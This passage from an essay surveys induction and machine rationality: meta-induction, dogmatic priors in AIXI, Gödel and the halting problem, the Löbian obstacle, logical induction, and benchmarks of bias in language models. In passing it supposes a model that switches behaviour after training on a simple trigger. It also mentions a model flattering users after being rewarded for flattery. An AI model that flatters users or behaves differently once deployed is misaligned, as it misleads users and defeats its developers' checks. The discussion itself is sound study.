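Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's reply by separating two levels of induction. Object-induction projects regularities in events, such as tosses of a coin. Meta-induction weights methods of predicting those events by their track records. Schurz argues that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any method available to the person using it. He does not try to prove that it will succeed, since a sceptic can always imagine a world in which no method does.

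He uses results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. In each round, every method in a pool predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1 and then receives a score, which is also between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist sees the predictions and past scores of all the methods, and predicts a weighted average. If a method's total score after n rounds is S, and there are m methods in the pool, the method's weight is

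$$e^{\eta S} \quad\text{with}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}$$

Suppose the pool contains only Laplace's rule and its counter-inductive twin, and the coin lands heads ten times. If a method's score in each round is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, Laplace's rule totals about 7.98 and the counter-inductive rule about 2.02. With two methods and ten rounds, η is about 0.71, so Laplace's rule gets about 69 times as much weight as its twin. The meta-inductivist therefore favors Laplace's rule, as the Bayesian agent does, but less strongly.

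Its average score can fall short of the best method's, and this shortfall is called regret. Schurz gives a limit on it that holds for every possible series of events:

$$\text{regret per round} \le 1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With ten methods in the pool, this is about 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. The proof requires no assumption about the world, but it does require that methods can predict fractions and that the penalty for an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their penalties.

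The averaging is essential. Suppose a meta-inductivist instead copies whichever method has the best record so far, and the pool contains one method that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails. An adversary who decides how the coin lands after seeing which method was copied can make the meta-inductivist wrong every time, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Averaging limits the losses by letting the meta-inductivist put 0.5 on heads.

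Suppose the pool also includes a clairvoyant who is always right about a fair coin. After 100 tosses her score is 100, while Laplace's rule and the counter-inductive rule have about 50 each. Her weight is then about 2.5 million times that of either rule, and the meta-inductivist's predictions almost exactly match hers. It would follow the counter-inductive rule in the same way if that rule had the best record. A machine can therefore reason non-inductively about events because it reasons inductively about its methods.

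Schurz argues that we are justified in continuing to prefer object-induction for now, because actual clairvoyants and prophets have a poor record compared with science. This argument appeals to past success, but he thinks it avoids Hume's circle because the proof has already justified learning from past success at the level of methods.

### How much the proof achieves

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusions Schurz draws from it, citing his own no-free-lunch theorems. He also doubts that the guarantee matters much to science, where people compare few theories and seldom switch between them. This is a good objection, because if scientists choose among three theories after 20 experiments, the formula allows a shortfall of about 0.41 per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

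Schurz raises the usual objection that these theorems treat every series of events as equally likely, and Wolpert gives his usual answer that he can average over all possible priors instead. Schurz replies that an equal average over all priors is itself a uniform prior. He gives the example of a single event whose probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average is one half. This example works only for a single event, such as one coin toss. For a series of tosses, averaging over the coin's possible biases gives Laplace's rule, which uses past tosses to predict later ones. But Schurz's general point holds if the average covers every possible prior on whole series, because it then favours no series over another.

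Wolpert also compares a meta-inductive method with a rival that backs the worst performers, like the perverse colleague in his argument about cross-validation. Schurz agrees that the rival would do just as well on other priors, but points out that his theorem covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. The meta-inductivist can add such a rival to its pool and will then do almost as well as the rival wherever the rival does best. The theorem doesn't cover rivals who claim to know better but keep their forecasts secret, but nobody could follow their advice.

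Sterkenburg thinks that Schurz's argument "goes a long way" but needs a very strong claim about the record of science. Meta-induction may give science more weight than any single rival and still predict something else, because many weaker rivals can together outweigh it. Science's record must be so much better that the combined forecast nearly matches its own. Even then, the argument only justifies following science now. If another method did better next year, the meta-inductivist would start to give that method more weight. *Crossing levels metainduction and the problem of induction* finds no convincing argument that the justification carries over from meta-induction to object-induction at all.

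The choice of methods in the pool also matters. A method that copies Laplace's rule until tomorrow and its counter-inductive counterpart afterwards has the same record today as Laplace's rule, which is Goodman's problem of "grue" again. Schurz replies that the meta-inductivist can do about as well as the best such hybrid by tracking only the basic methods that hybrids are made from, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. He also allows the pool to grow, provided it grows less than exponentially. This protects the meta-inductivist's average score over many rounds, but it gives no reason to think that a switch won't happen tomorrow.

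The proof of Schurz's theorem is deductive, so a counter-inductive machine could check it even if it distrusted everything it had learned from experience. If the machine doubted its own rule, it could guard against being wrong by starting a new pool today, with equal weights for that rule and Laplace's. It would then be sure of doing nearly as well as the better of the two. But a machine with a credence of 1 in its own rule would see no reason to do this, because it would calculate that mixing in Laplace's forecasts could only lower its expected score.

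### An agent that never finds out

A forecaster of coin tosses sees every result, but an agent that acts usually sees only the results of the action it chose, so it can make another kind of permanent error. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied this error in AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. It gives a positive weight to every computable environment, updates these weights by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

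Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy (a rule for choosing actions).

1. Take any policy that a computer could follow, and any ordinary prior.
2. Define an extra environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
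3. Combine the two, with a weight of 1/2 for the extra environment and ε/2 for the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number.

If ε is 0.01, the extra environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the expected reward for departing from the policy is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099$$

even if the ordinary prior predicts a perfect reward for doing so. As long as the policy itself has an expected reward above 0.01, the agent sticks to it. And while it does, both parts of its prior make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

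In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right. A dogmatic agent keeps to that policy and scores 1/3, although guessing at random would score 1/2. The policy could also be counter-inductive. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the agent always bets on the side that has come up less often, it will soon win only 30 per cent of its bets. It sees how every toss lands and can work out that the opposite bet would have won more often, but it believes that placing that bet would end all future reward. If the coin always landed heads, however, the agent's expected reward would eventually fall below 0.01, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that it keeps to the policy.

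This agent is coherent, updates correctly and maximises expected utility, so it meets all the formal standards of rationality. It also does ordinary induction well, because it learns to predict the results of its own actions. Someone who thinks rationality means responding to reasons can still object that the agent has no evidence for hell, although it also has none against it and, given its beliefs, would be reckless to look for any.

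Building in the mistake takes a surprisingly small change. As with Solomonoff induction, a prior can come from a choice of programming language, and when ε is 0.01, the translator from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one is only seven bits long. A change of that size raises the limit on an ideal predictor's mistakes by seven, but it can ruin an agent's behaviour for ever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result for any Bayesian mixture over a broad class of environments.

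There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can still learn to predict digits, because threats about the future don't affect it. Bayesian agents that look far enough ahead also do well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent. Otherwise, the usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter warn that this can require actions that the agent expects to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward, and some environments do contain traps.

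### Could training produce such a machine?

Leike and Hutter chose their priors to cause trouble, and they regard the corresponding programming languages as unnatural, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Real systems get their habits from training, which mostly works against counter-induction. During training, developers usually penalise a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. For ten heads in a row, that penalty would total 2.4 for Laplace's rule and 17.5 for the counter-inductive rule. A model trained on regular data would therefore lose a general habit of expecting reversals.

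A machine could learn to expect reversals of past patterns in particular settings. A model trained on records of card games, for example, should learn that aces become rarer as players draw them. A developer could also reward a model for betting against every pattern. That model would be counter-inductive about events, but its training would still be inductive, because it would carry over a habit from past examples to new ones.

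Training cannot directly rule out a system that predicts inductively on all the training data and counter-inductively afterwards, because it receives the same penalty as an ordinary system. Neural networks' bias towards simple functions makes an arbitrary switch unlikely, but this bias offers less reassurance if the switch depends on something simple that never varied during training.

The dogmatic agent seems a more realistic worry, at least in a mild form, because systems that learn by acting help determine what data they get. Suppose a delivery robot receives a large penalty for crossing a flooded bridge and learns to take a longer road. The flood goes down, but the robot never tries the bridge again. Each successful delivery confirms that the long road works, and the robot's forecasts for that road may be excellent. Developers who checked only those forecasts would find nothing wrong.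 To discover the error, they would have to send the robot over the bridge or give it data from another robot that had crossed.

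## What do proofs about computation say about the limits of machine rationality?

The robot that avoids the bridge could correct its mistake by crossing once. No amount of data, training or computing speed would remove some other limits on machines, because mathematicians have proved that no program can overcome them. These proofs rule out some things that a perfectly rational agent would need. They don't show that machines must be irrational or that human minds are not machines, although people sometimes cite them as evidence for these claims.

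### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, and one that counts upwards without a limit does not. It is harder to tell whether a program will stop if it goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved him right or wrong, so nobody knows whether the program stops. Running it and waiting will settle the matter only if it does stop.

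A general test for whether a program stops would settle it, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. Suppose a programmer claims to have written one, called Test, which takes any program and input and always correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". She could then write a second program, Contrary, which works as follows.

1. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Test to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text.
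2. If Test answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Test answers "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

Now she runs Contrary on its own text. Contrary loops if Test answers that it will stop, and stops if Test answers that it will run for ever. Test is wrong either way, so it is not the general test she claimed. Wolpert's lamp, which has to be off to answer "yes", works the same way. Partial tests are still possible, because a program can correctly recognise many endless loops and answer "don't know" in the other cases.

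### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two related theorems about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer could check every step of a derivation. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that for any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic, there is some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

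No system that proves only truths about programs can settle, for every program, whether it stops. If one could, a computer could search the system's proofs until it found the one that settled a given case. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no computer can do. So for any such system, at least one program runs forever although the system cannot prove that it does.

Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". A consistent system cannot prove it, so it is true. His second theorem shows that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. A proof of consistency would not be very reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

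The Gödel sentence is unprovable only in one system. People often mistakenly conclude that some truths can never be proved at all. Anyone can add the sentence as an axiom, though the enlarged system then has a new Gödel sentence. The theorems also don't apply to some parts of mathematics. For example, Alfred Tarski showed that a standard version of Euclidean geometry is complete and that a program can decide every statement in it.

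### Is perfect rationality a futile goal?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite the halting problem and Gödel's theorems as grounds for thinking that machines cannot be perfectly rational. They are right if perfect rationality includes full coherence, which requires certainty about every theorem. Suppose a robot can compute a credence for any statement. An engineer writes a program that computes the robot's credence in "this program will print 1", then prints 0 if that credence is above one half and 1 otherwise. The program finishes in a finite number of steps, so arithmetic alone settles what it prints, and a perfectly coherent robot would be certain of the right answer. This robot cannot be, because the statement is false if its credence is above one half and true otherwise. An engineer could write such a program for any robot whose credences come from a program.

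This does not make the robot irrational in any useful sense, because every other computable design has a similar blind spot. The robot that gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain is different, since it could have fixed its credences with one subtraction. Bounded optimality accounts for this difference because it compares a program only with others that could run on the same machine. Under the ideal standard, every finite thinker would be irrational, and the word would no longer separate good reasoners from bad ones.

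### Lucas, Penrose and the human exception

Some philosophers have argued that these limits don't apply to people. The best-known argument, in Lucas's *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), has roughly these steps.

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so what it can produce as true is what the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence that the system cannot prove.
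3. The machine therefore cannot produce this sentence as true.
4. A human can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the human mind is not that machine, and since the same goes for every other machine, it is not a machine at all.

Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own.

The fourth step is the weak one. Gödel proved only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and it became the standard reply. Even experts often cannot tell whether a system is consistent. In 1932, the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised, but two other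 logicians later proved the system inconsistent. A system that captured a whole human mind would be much harder to assess. Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct their mistakes when they notice them. He contrasted this with an inconsistent system, which would prove anything. But an engineer could also build a machine that withdraws one of its claims when it detects a contradiction.

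In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty with a new version of the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes. Suppose a system F captures a mathematician's reasoning exactly. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, is also sound, and she can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ covers everything she can conclude on this supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose infers that no such F exists.

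This version of the argument requires the mathematician to know that her own reasoning is sound. But mathematicians make mistakes, and the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem wasn't found until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that claiming to know that one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. This seems the stronger objection, because if Chalmers is right, we can't infer from the contradiction whether the mathematician is a machine.

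Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, also concludes that the theorems alone do not show that minds are not mechanical. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, but admitted that it did not follow from his theorems.

People have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can point out that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did, and nobody would call him irrational for this.

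### A sequence for every predictor

Putnam used the same trick against learning machines in 1963. His target was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Take any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, and construct a sequence by always choosing the digit that the program considers less likely. If the program gives both digits the same probability, choose 1. Against Laplace's rule, the sequence begins like this:

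| Digit | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Digit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 0 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3/5 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sixth | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is an easily predicted alternation of 1s and 0s, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. A better program would predict the alternation, but some other sequence would defeat it in the same way. That sequence is always computable, because anyone with a copy of the predictor can calculate it. A predictor that names a single digit each time would be wrong every time on the sequence constructed to defeat it.

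This argument shows that every computable predictor fails to predict some computable pattern that another program could predict perfectly. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, it does not depend on treating all possible worlds as equally likely. In practice, such a pattern would have to come from something that could do all the predictor's calculations, such as an opponent with a copy of the program. The predictor could limit its errors by guessing at random, just as random play limits losses in rock-paper-scissors.

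Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by proposing hypotheses and keeping the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg disagrees in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. This method finds the right pattern only if someone proposes it, and no program can list all the computable patterns without also listing programs that get stuck. If scientists may get their hypotheses from an outside source, a Bayesian machine may too, and it will then do just as well. So conjecture gives people no advantage here unless the human ability to invent hypotheses is uncomputable, which nobody has shown.

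Solomonoff's ideal predictor eventually learns every computable sequence. It can do so only because it is uncomputable, which prevents anyone from computing a sequence that defeats it. But a computer can approximate its weights. The longer the computer runs all the possible programs, the more it finds that fit the data, so its estimate of their total weight rises towards the true value. Sterkenburg considers whether this is enough to make the predictor a universal learning machine, one that does at least as well in the long run as any other. If everything that a computer can approximate from below in this way counts as a learning machine, Solomonoff's predictor seems to be universal.

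Sterkenburg objects that a prediction is a ratio of two weights, so it can rise or fall as the estimates of both weights rise. For example, 0.03/0.05 is 0.6, but if the denominator rises to 0.06, the ratio falls to 0.5. The predictions therefore do not belong to the class that made the predictor look universal. Widening the class to include them does not help, because Putnam's construction works again within the wider class and at every higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal learning machine. The argument does not rule out Schurz's meta-inductivist, which competes only with the methods in its pool. That pool can never include every computable predictor.

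### Which model does an inductive agent inhabit?

In his Glass Bead essay, the philosopher Reza Negarestani draws the more ambitious conclusion that a purely inductive agent could never know which model it inhabits, and that any description of such an agent is therefore arbitrary. In logic, a model is a structure in which a set of axioms is true. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of arithmetic, but the usual axioms also have non-standard models, with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. The Gödel sentence is true in the standard model and false in some of the others. Negarestani reasons that because the agent cannot prove its Gödel sentence, it cannot know which kind of model it is in.

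The theorems do imply that a consistent system of arithmetic has models of both kinds and that no proof within the system can distinguish them. The rest of the argument needs further premises.

- The agent's beliefs must be the theorems of one fixed, consistent system. A program that assigns probabilities and revises them is computable, but its beliefs need not have this form.
- Knowing must mean proving. Negarestani stipulates this, but it is an odd requirement for an inductive agent, which ordinarily accepts conclusions that it cannot prove.
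- The agent must inhabit a model of its axioms. An agent lives in the physical world, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to live in a non-standard model of arithmetic.

Negarestani adapted his argument from Putnam's argument against any computational account of the human mind. He accepts Jeff Buechner's objections that Putnam's version claimed too much, and restricts his own to agents that use only induction. (In Studia Semiotyczne, Buechner argues against Lucas, Penrose and Putnam together.) Negarestani suggests that an agent could avoid the problem by combining induction with deduction and abduction. But if a program carries out the combination, and its conclusions are the theorems of a consistent system with enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorems apply to it just as they do to the purely inductive agent.

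Another argument in the same essay makes a similar point without Gödel. Bertrand Russell observed that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" an unreal past. A learning machine likewise has only its present records, and it can't use them to prove that they are accurate. This is a good sceptical argument, but it applies to everyone with a memory, not just to machines.

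### Trusting a successor's proofs

Gödel's second theorem makes trouble for an agent that wants to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. It would help if the agent could prove that whatever its system proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this is possible. If □φ means "the system proves φ", and ⊢ marks what the system F can prove, then

$$\text{if } F \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } F \vdash \varphi$$

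So the system can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway.

Suppose F proves "if F proves φ, then φ". If we add "not φ" to F as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that F does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So adding "not φ" to F produces a contradiction, which means that F proves φ.

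Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge only after proving that the bridge will hold. Its owners offer it a faster controller with the same axioms and rule. Before accepting, the robot tries to prove that any bridge the new controller approves will hold. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular bridge only if it can already prove that the bridge will hold. It would therefore have to redo the new controller's work, and it has the same problem trusting its own future proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

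The robot could accept a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose it has ten extra axioms, each stating that the basic axioms and the earlier extras are together sound. It can then trust a successor that has only the first nine, which can trust one that has the first eight, and so on. The tenth successor has no extra axioms and cannot trust even an exact copy of itself.

The obstacle affects agents that accept nothing but proof. People trust a colleague's proofs because her earlier ones were right. The robot could similarly test the new controller on a thousand bridges whose strength engineers already know. This would be induction, and here it would give the robot more reason to trust the controller than deduction does.

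### Prices for unproved theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a machine might reason in this way about mathematics. Someone who does not know the 87,653rd digit of π needs time to calculate it, not more observations. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who has not, so the usual standard, which rules out any Dutch book, is too strict.

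"Logical Induction" therefore uses a weaker standard. It treats an agent's credences as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem-prover gradually settles statements. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, and each must choose its trades for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited while its possible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

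Suppose that each day an agent sets a price for a new share that pays $1 if a particular, very late digit of π is a 7, and that no quick calculation can predict these digits. If the price were always 20 cents, a trader who sold the agent one share a day would collect $200 over 1,000 days and eventually pay out only about $100. Since this profit would keep growing forever, a logical inductor's price has to move towards 10 cents. A trader could also make Dutch books against an agent that kept paying 60 cents each for shares in two statements that cannot both be true, so a logical inductor learns to price such statements consistently before it can prove either one.

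The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a program can compute prices of this kind for any theorem-prover. The method combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which that trader gains nothing.

This separates a gap in knowledge from a failure of reason fairly exactly. If only a very long calculation could improve one of the agent's credences, the agent has a gap in its knowledge. If a quick strategy could profit for ever by betting against its credences, the agent is reasoning badly, because it could have used that strategy itself. The engineer's program that prints the opposite of what the robot expects is also less troubling by this standard. If new versions of it keep appearing, a logical inductor's credence that each will print 1 settles near one half, because a trader could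 profit by betting against a credence that stayed well above or below that.

Logical inductors also learn to expect that their later credences will be more accurate than their present ones. This trust is weaker than the kind Löb's theorem rules out, because it does not require certainty that every future conclusion is true. Similarly, a logical inductor never gets a proof that its axioms are consistent, but its credence in their consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1. Lucas's human, who believes a system is consistent without being able to prove it, is in much the same position.

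Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is impractical. It wastes computing power, it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so its prices could be absurd for a very long time. It also cannot become certain of every true generalisation by checking cases. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable from the algorithm's axioms, the algorithm's credence in it would stay below 1 no matter how many even numbers it checked. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose credences are coherent in the limit can avoid this.

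Even in mathematics, where induction might seem least necessary because the axioms already settle what follows from them, a machine with limited time has to form expectations about calculations it has not finished. A logical inductor forms them by induction from the calculations it has finished. For example, it assigns a probability of about 10% to a digit of π being 7 when it cannot compute that digit, because about a tenth of the digits it has computed are 7s.

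## Are today's AI systems irrational?

Nobody runs a logical inductor in practice, but researchers have tested many of the language models that people do use, mostly with questions that psychologists and economists devised to catch people reasoning badly. In the tests so far, models seldom prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or pick an option that is plainly worse than another. They do much worse when the wording or order of a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

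### Eight biases in 45 models

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many of these biases in people from the 1970s onwards, and researchers repeated their tests in early studies of language models. In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reported in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* that the same model gave very different answers to the same task, some correct and some illogical.

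Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, ran a much larger test on 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, made 25 variants of each by changing details such as numbers and occupations, and phrased every variant at five levels of detail. They collected almost 2.9 million answers. One of their examples illustrates framing, in which how a fact is presented changes a decision. Someone must choose between two equally qualified surgeons, one with a mortality rate of 11 per cent and the other with a success rate of 83 per cent. The first surgeon is better, because 89 per cent of her patients survive, but the second description sounds more encouraging.

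Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. They lowered availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) by up to 14.9 per cent. But they increased overattribution (attributing behaviour to people's character when their circumstances explain it) by up to 8.8 per cent.

Some of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased may be perfectly rational. In another of their illustrations, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. They classify guessing that the second person is the therapist as representativeness bias, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be. But clothes are evidence. Suppose half of electricians and one therapist in a hundred wear overalls, while one electrician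 in ten and six therapists in ten wear dress clothes. The odds that the well-dressed person is the therapist are then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 300 \text{ to } 1$$

Their illustration of prospect theory bias, which means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, has a similar problem. The choice is between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the certain 100 as biased. But someone who has no money and needs 100 coins for the bus home should not gamble. Models showed higher rates of bias on these two categories than on most others. If the actual test scenarios resemble the illustrations, some of the choices counted as biased are sensible.

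*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both theoretical and practical rationality with questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields. It found that models were highly rational overall, and more so in concrete scenarios than in abstract ones. But its scores mix very different things. On the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, a model gets a good score by claiming to love thinking, which tells us little about whether its beliefs fit the evidence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, a model scores as more rational the more often it betrays its partner, although Neyman's theorem shows that players with limited memory can cooperate in equilibrium.

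### Dice, doors and a golden sheep

Probability puzzles avoid some of these disputes because they have provably correct answers. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight recent models 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. They ran each model with and without written-out reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the exercises and 0.59 on the puzzles. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the puzzles, at 0.84.

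When Avena and colleagues disguised famous puzzles without changing the underlying mathematics, AI systems' accuracy fell by over 20 per cent on average. This breaks the condition that a rational agent should make the same decision when the same problem comes in a different form. The drop is more revealing than failure on a hard puzzle, which may only show a lack of ability.

One of their puzzles changes the answer as well as the story. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host knows which, opens another door to reveal an animal, and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because a billionaire will pay a fortune for it. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing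 at random if there are two, and happens to reveal the ordinary one.

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a choice of two sheep and would have revealed the ordinary one half the time. It can't hide the ordinary sheep, because that is now in plain view. So the probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is

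$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

and she should not switch. Several models advised her to switch, as in the famous version.

Wrong suggestions also misled the models. When the prompt included an opinion with a wrong number, accuracy fell by 11 per cent relative to the original score. It fell by 7 per cent when the researchers added a fallacious argument of their own, and by 34 per cent when they used a wrong argument that one of the models had produced earlier. Giving some weight to another person's opinion can be rational, but a model that could solve the puzzle unaided could have checked the argument. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 puzzles, but every model did worse when given bad advice.

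### Do models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can test a model's preferences without having a correct answer, because they only check whether its choices are consistent with each other. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. This property is called transitivity. An agent without it is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together lose it money.

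In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on choices between pairs of gambles. One set, which Tversky used on people in 1969, ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Someone might choose the larger prize when the odds are nearly the same but the better odds when they differ more, and so prefer gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A.

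The models' answers vary from run to run, so the researchers tested two probabilistic versions of transitivity. The first requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The second treats each answer as following a consistent ranking drawn at random from a set. Only 11 of the 600 tests on 60,000 choices gave substantial evidence of a violation, and all 11 involved models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

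This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with no preferences among the gambles could have achieved it. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always named the first gamble would therefore have chosen each gamble half the time, which would not have counted as a violation of either version.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested whether twelve models chose rationally among investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models almost never chose an investment with both a lower expected return and a higher risk than another, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another position in the list could change how much a model valued it. So could adding a third investment that was plainly worse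 than one of the first two, although a worse option gives no reason to reconsider them.

To see how this can change a decision, suppose that a model gives options A and B internal scores u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub>. At a standard setting, its probability of choosing A rather than B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Suppose that adding the worse option reduces the gap between the scores by 1. If the gap was 3, the probability of A falls only from 95 to 88 per cent. If the gap was 0.3, it falls from 57 to 33 per cent, so the model becomes more likely to choose B. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that the instability appears only when a model is nearly indifferent. A company selling investment B could still profit by adding a decoy to the list, as shops do with human customers.

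All twelve models were averse to risk, some much more than others. That isn't irrational, since how much risk to accept depends on what an investor wants. The models had to answer with a single token, so the results show how they choose without deliberating.

### Bad values or bad reasoning?

If a model gives bad financial advice, it may be pursuing the wrong aim or pursuing the right aim badly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the second failure separately. They define "rational value risk" as

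$$\text{risk} = E[U(\text{rational answers})] - E[U(\text{the model's answers})]$$

where E[U] is the average utility of the answers under the values in question. They found such a gap across the models they tested, and training a model on the desired values reduced it without removing it.

The separation is a good idea, because a model that flatters users after developers rewarded it for flattery may be quite rational in the practical sense. But the measure depends on what counts as a rational answer. For conversations, Qian and He used the answers of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the standard. On one set of conversations, an independent judge scored these at 0.713 and a small Llama model's answers at 0.492, giving the Llama model a risk of 0.221. For mathematics and programming, they assumed that a rational model would always be right, so the risk is the share of wrong answers.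 This counts mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge as irrationality.

The small Llama model also served as the judge, scoring DeepSeek's answers at 0.643 and its own at 0.524. These scores don't show that it could have given better answers, just as people can often recognise a better novel than they could write. A model fails in practical rationality only if it could have given a better answer, which is the comparison used in bounded optimality.

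### Learning to make human mistakes

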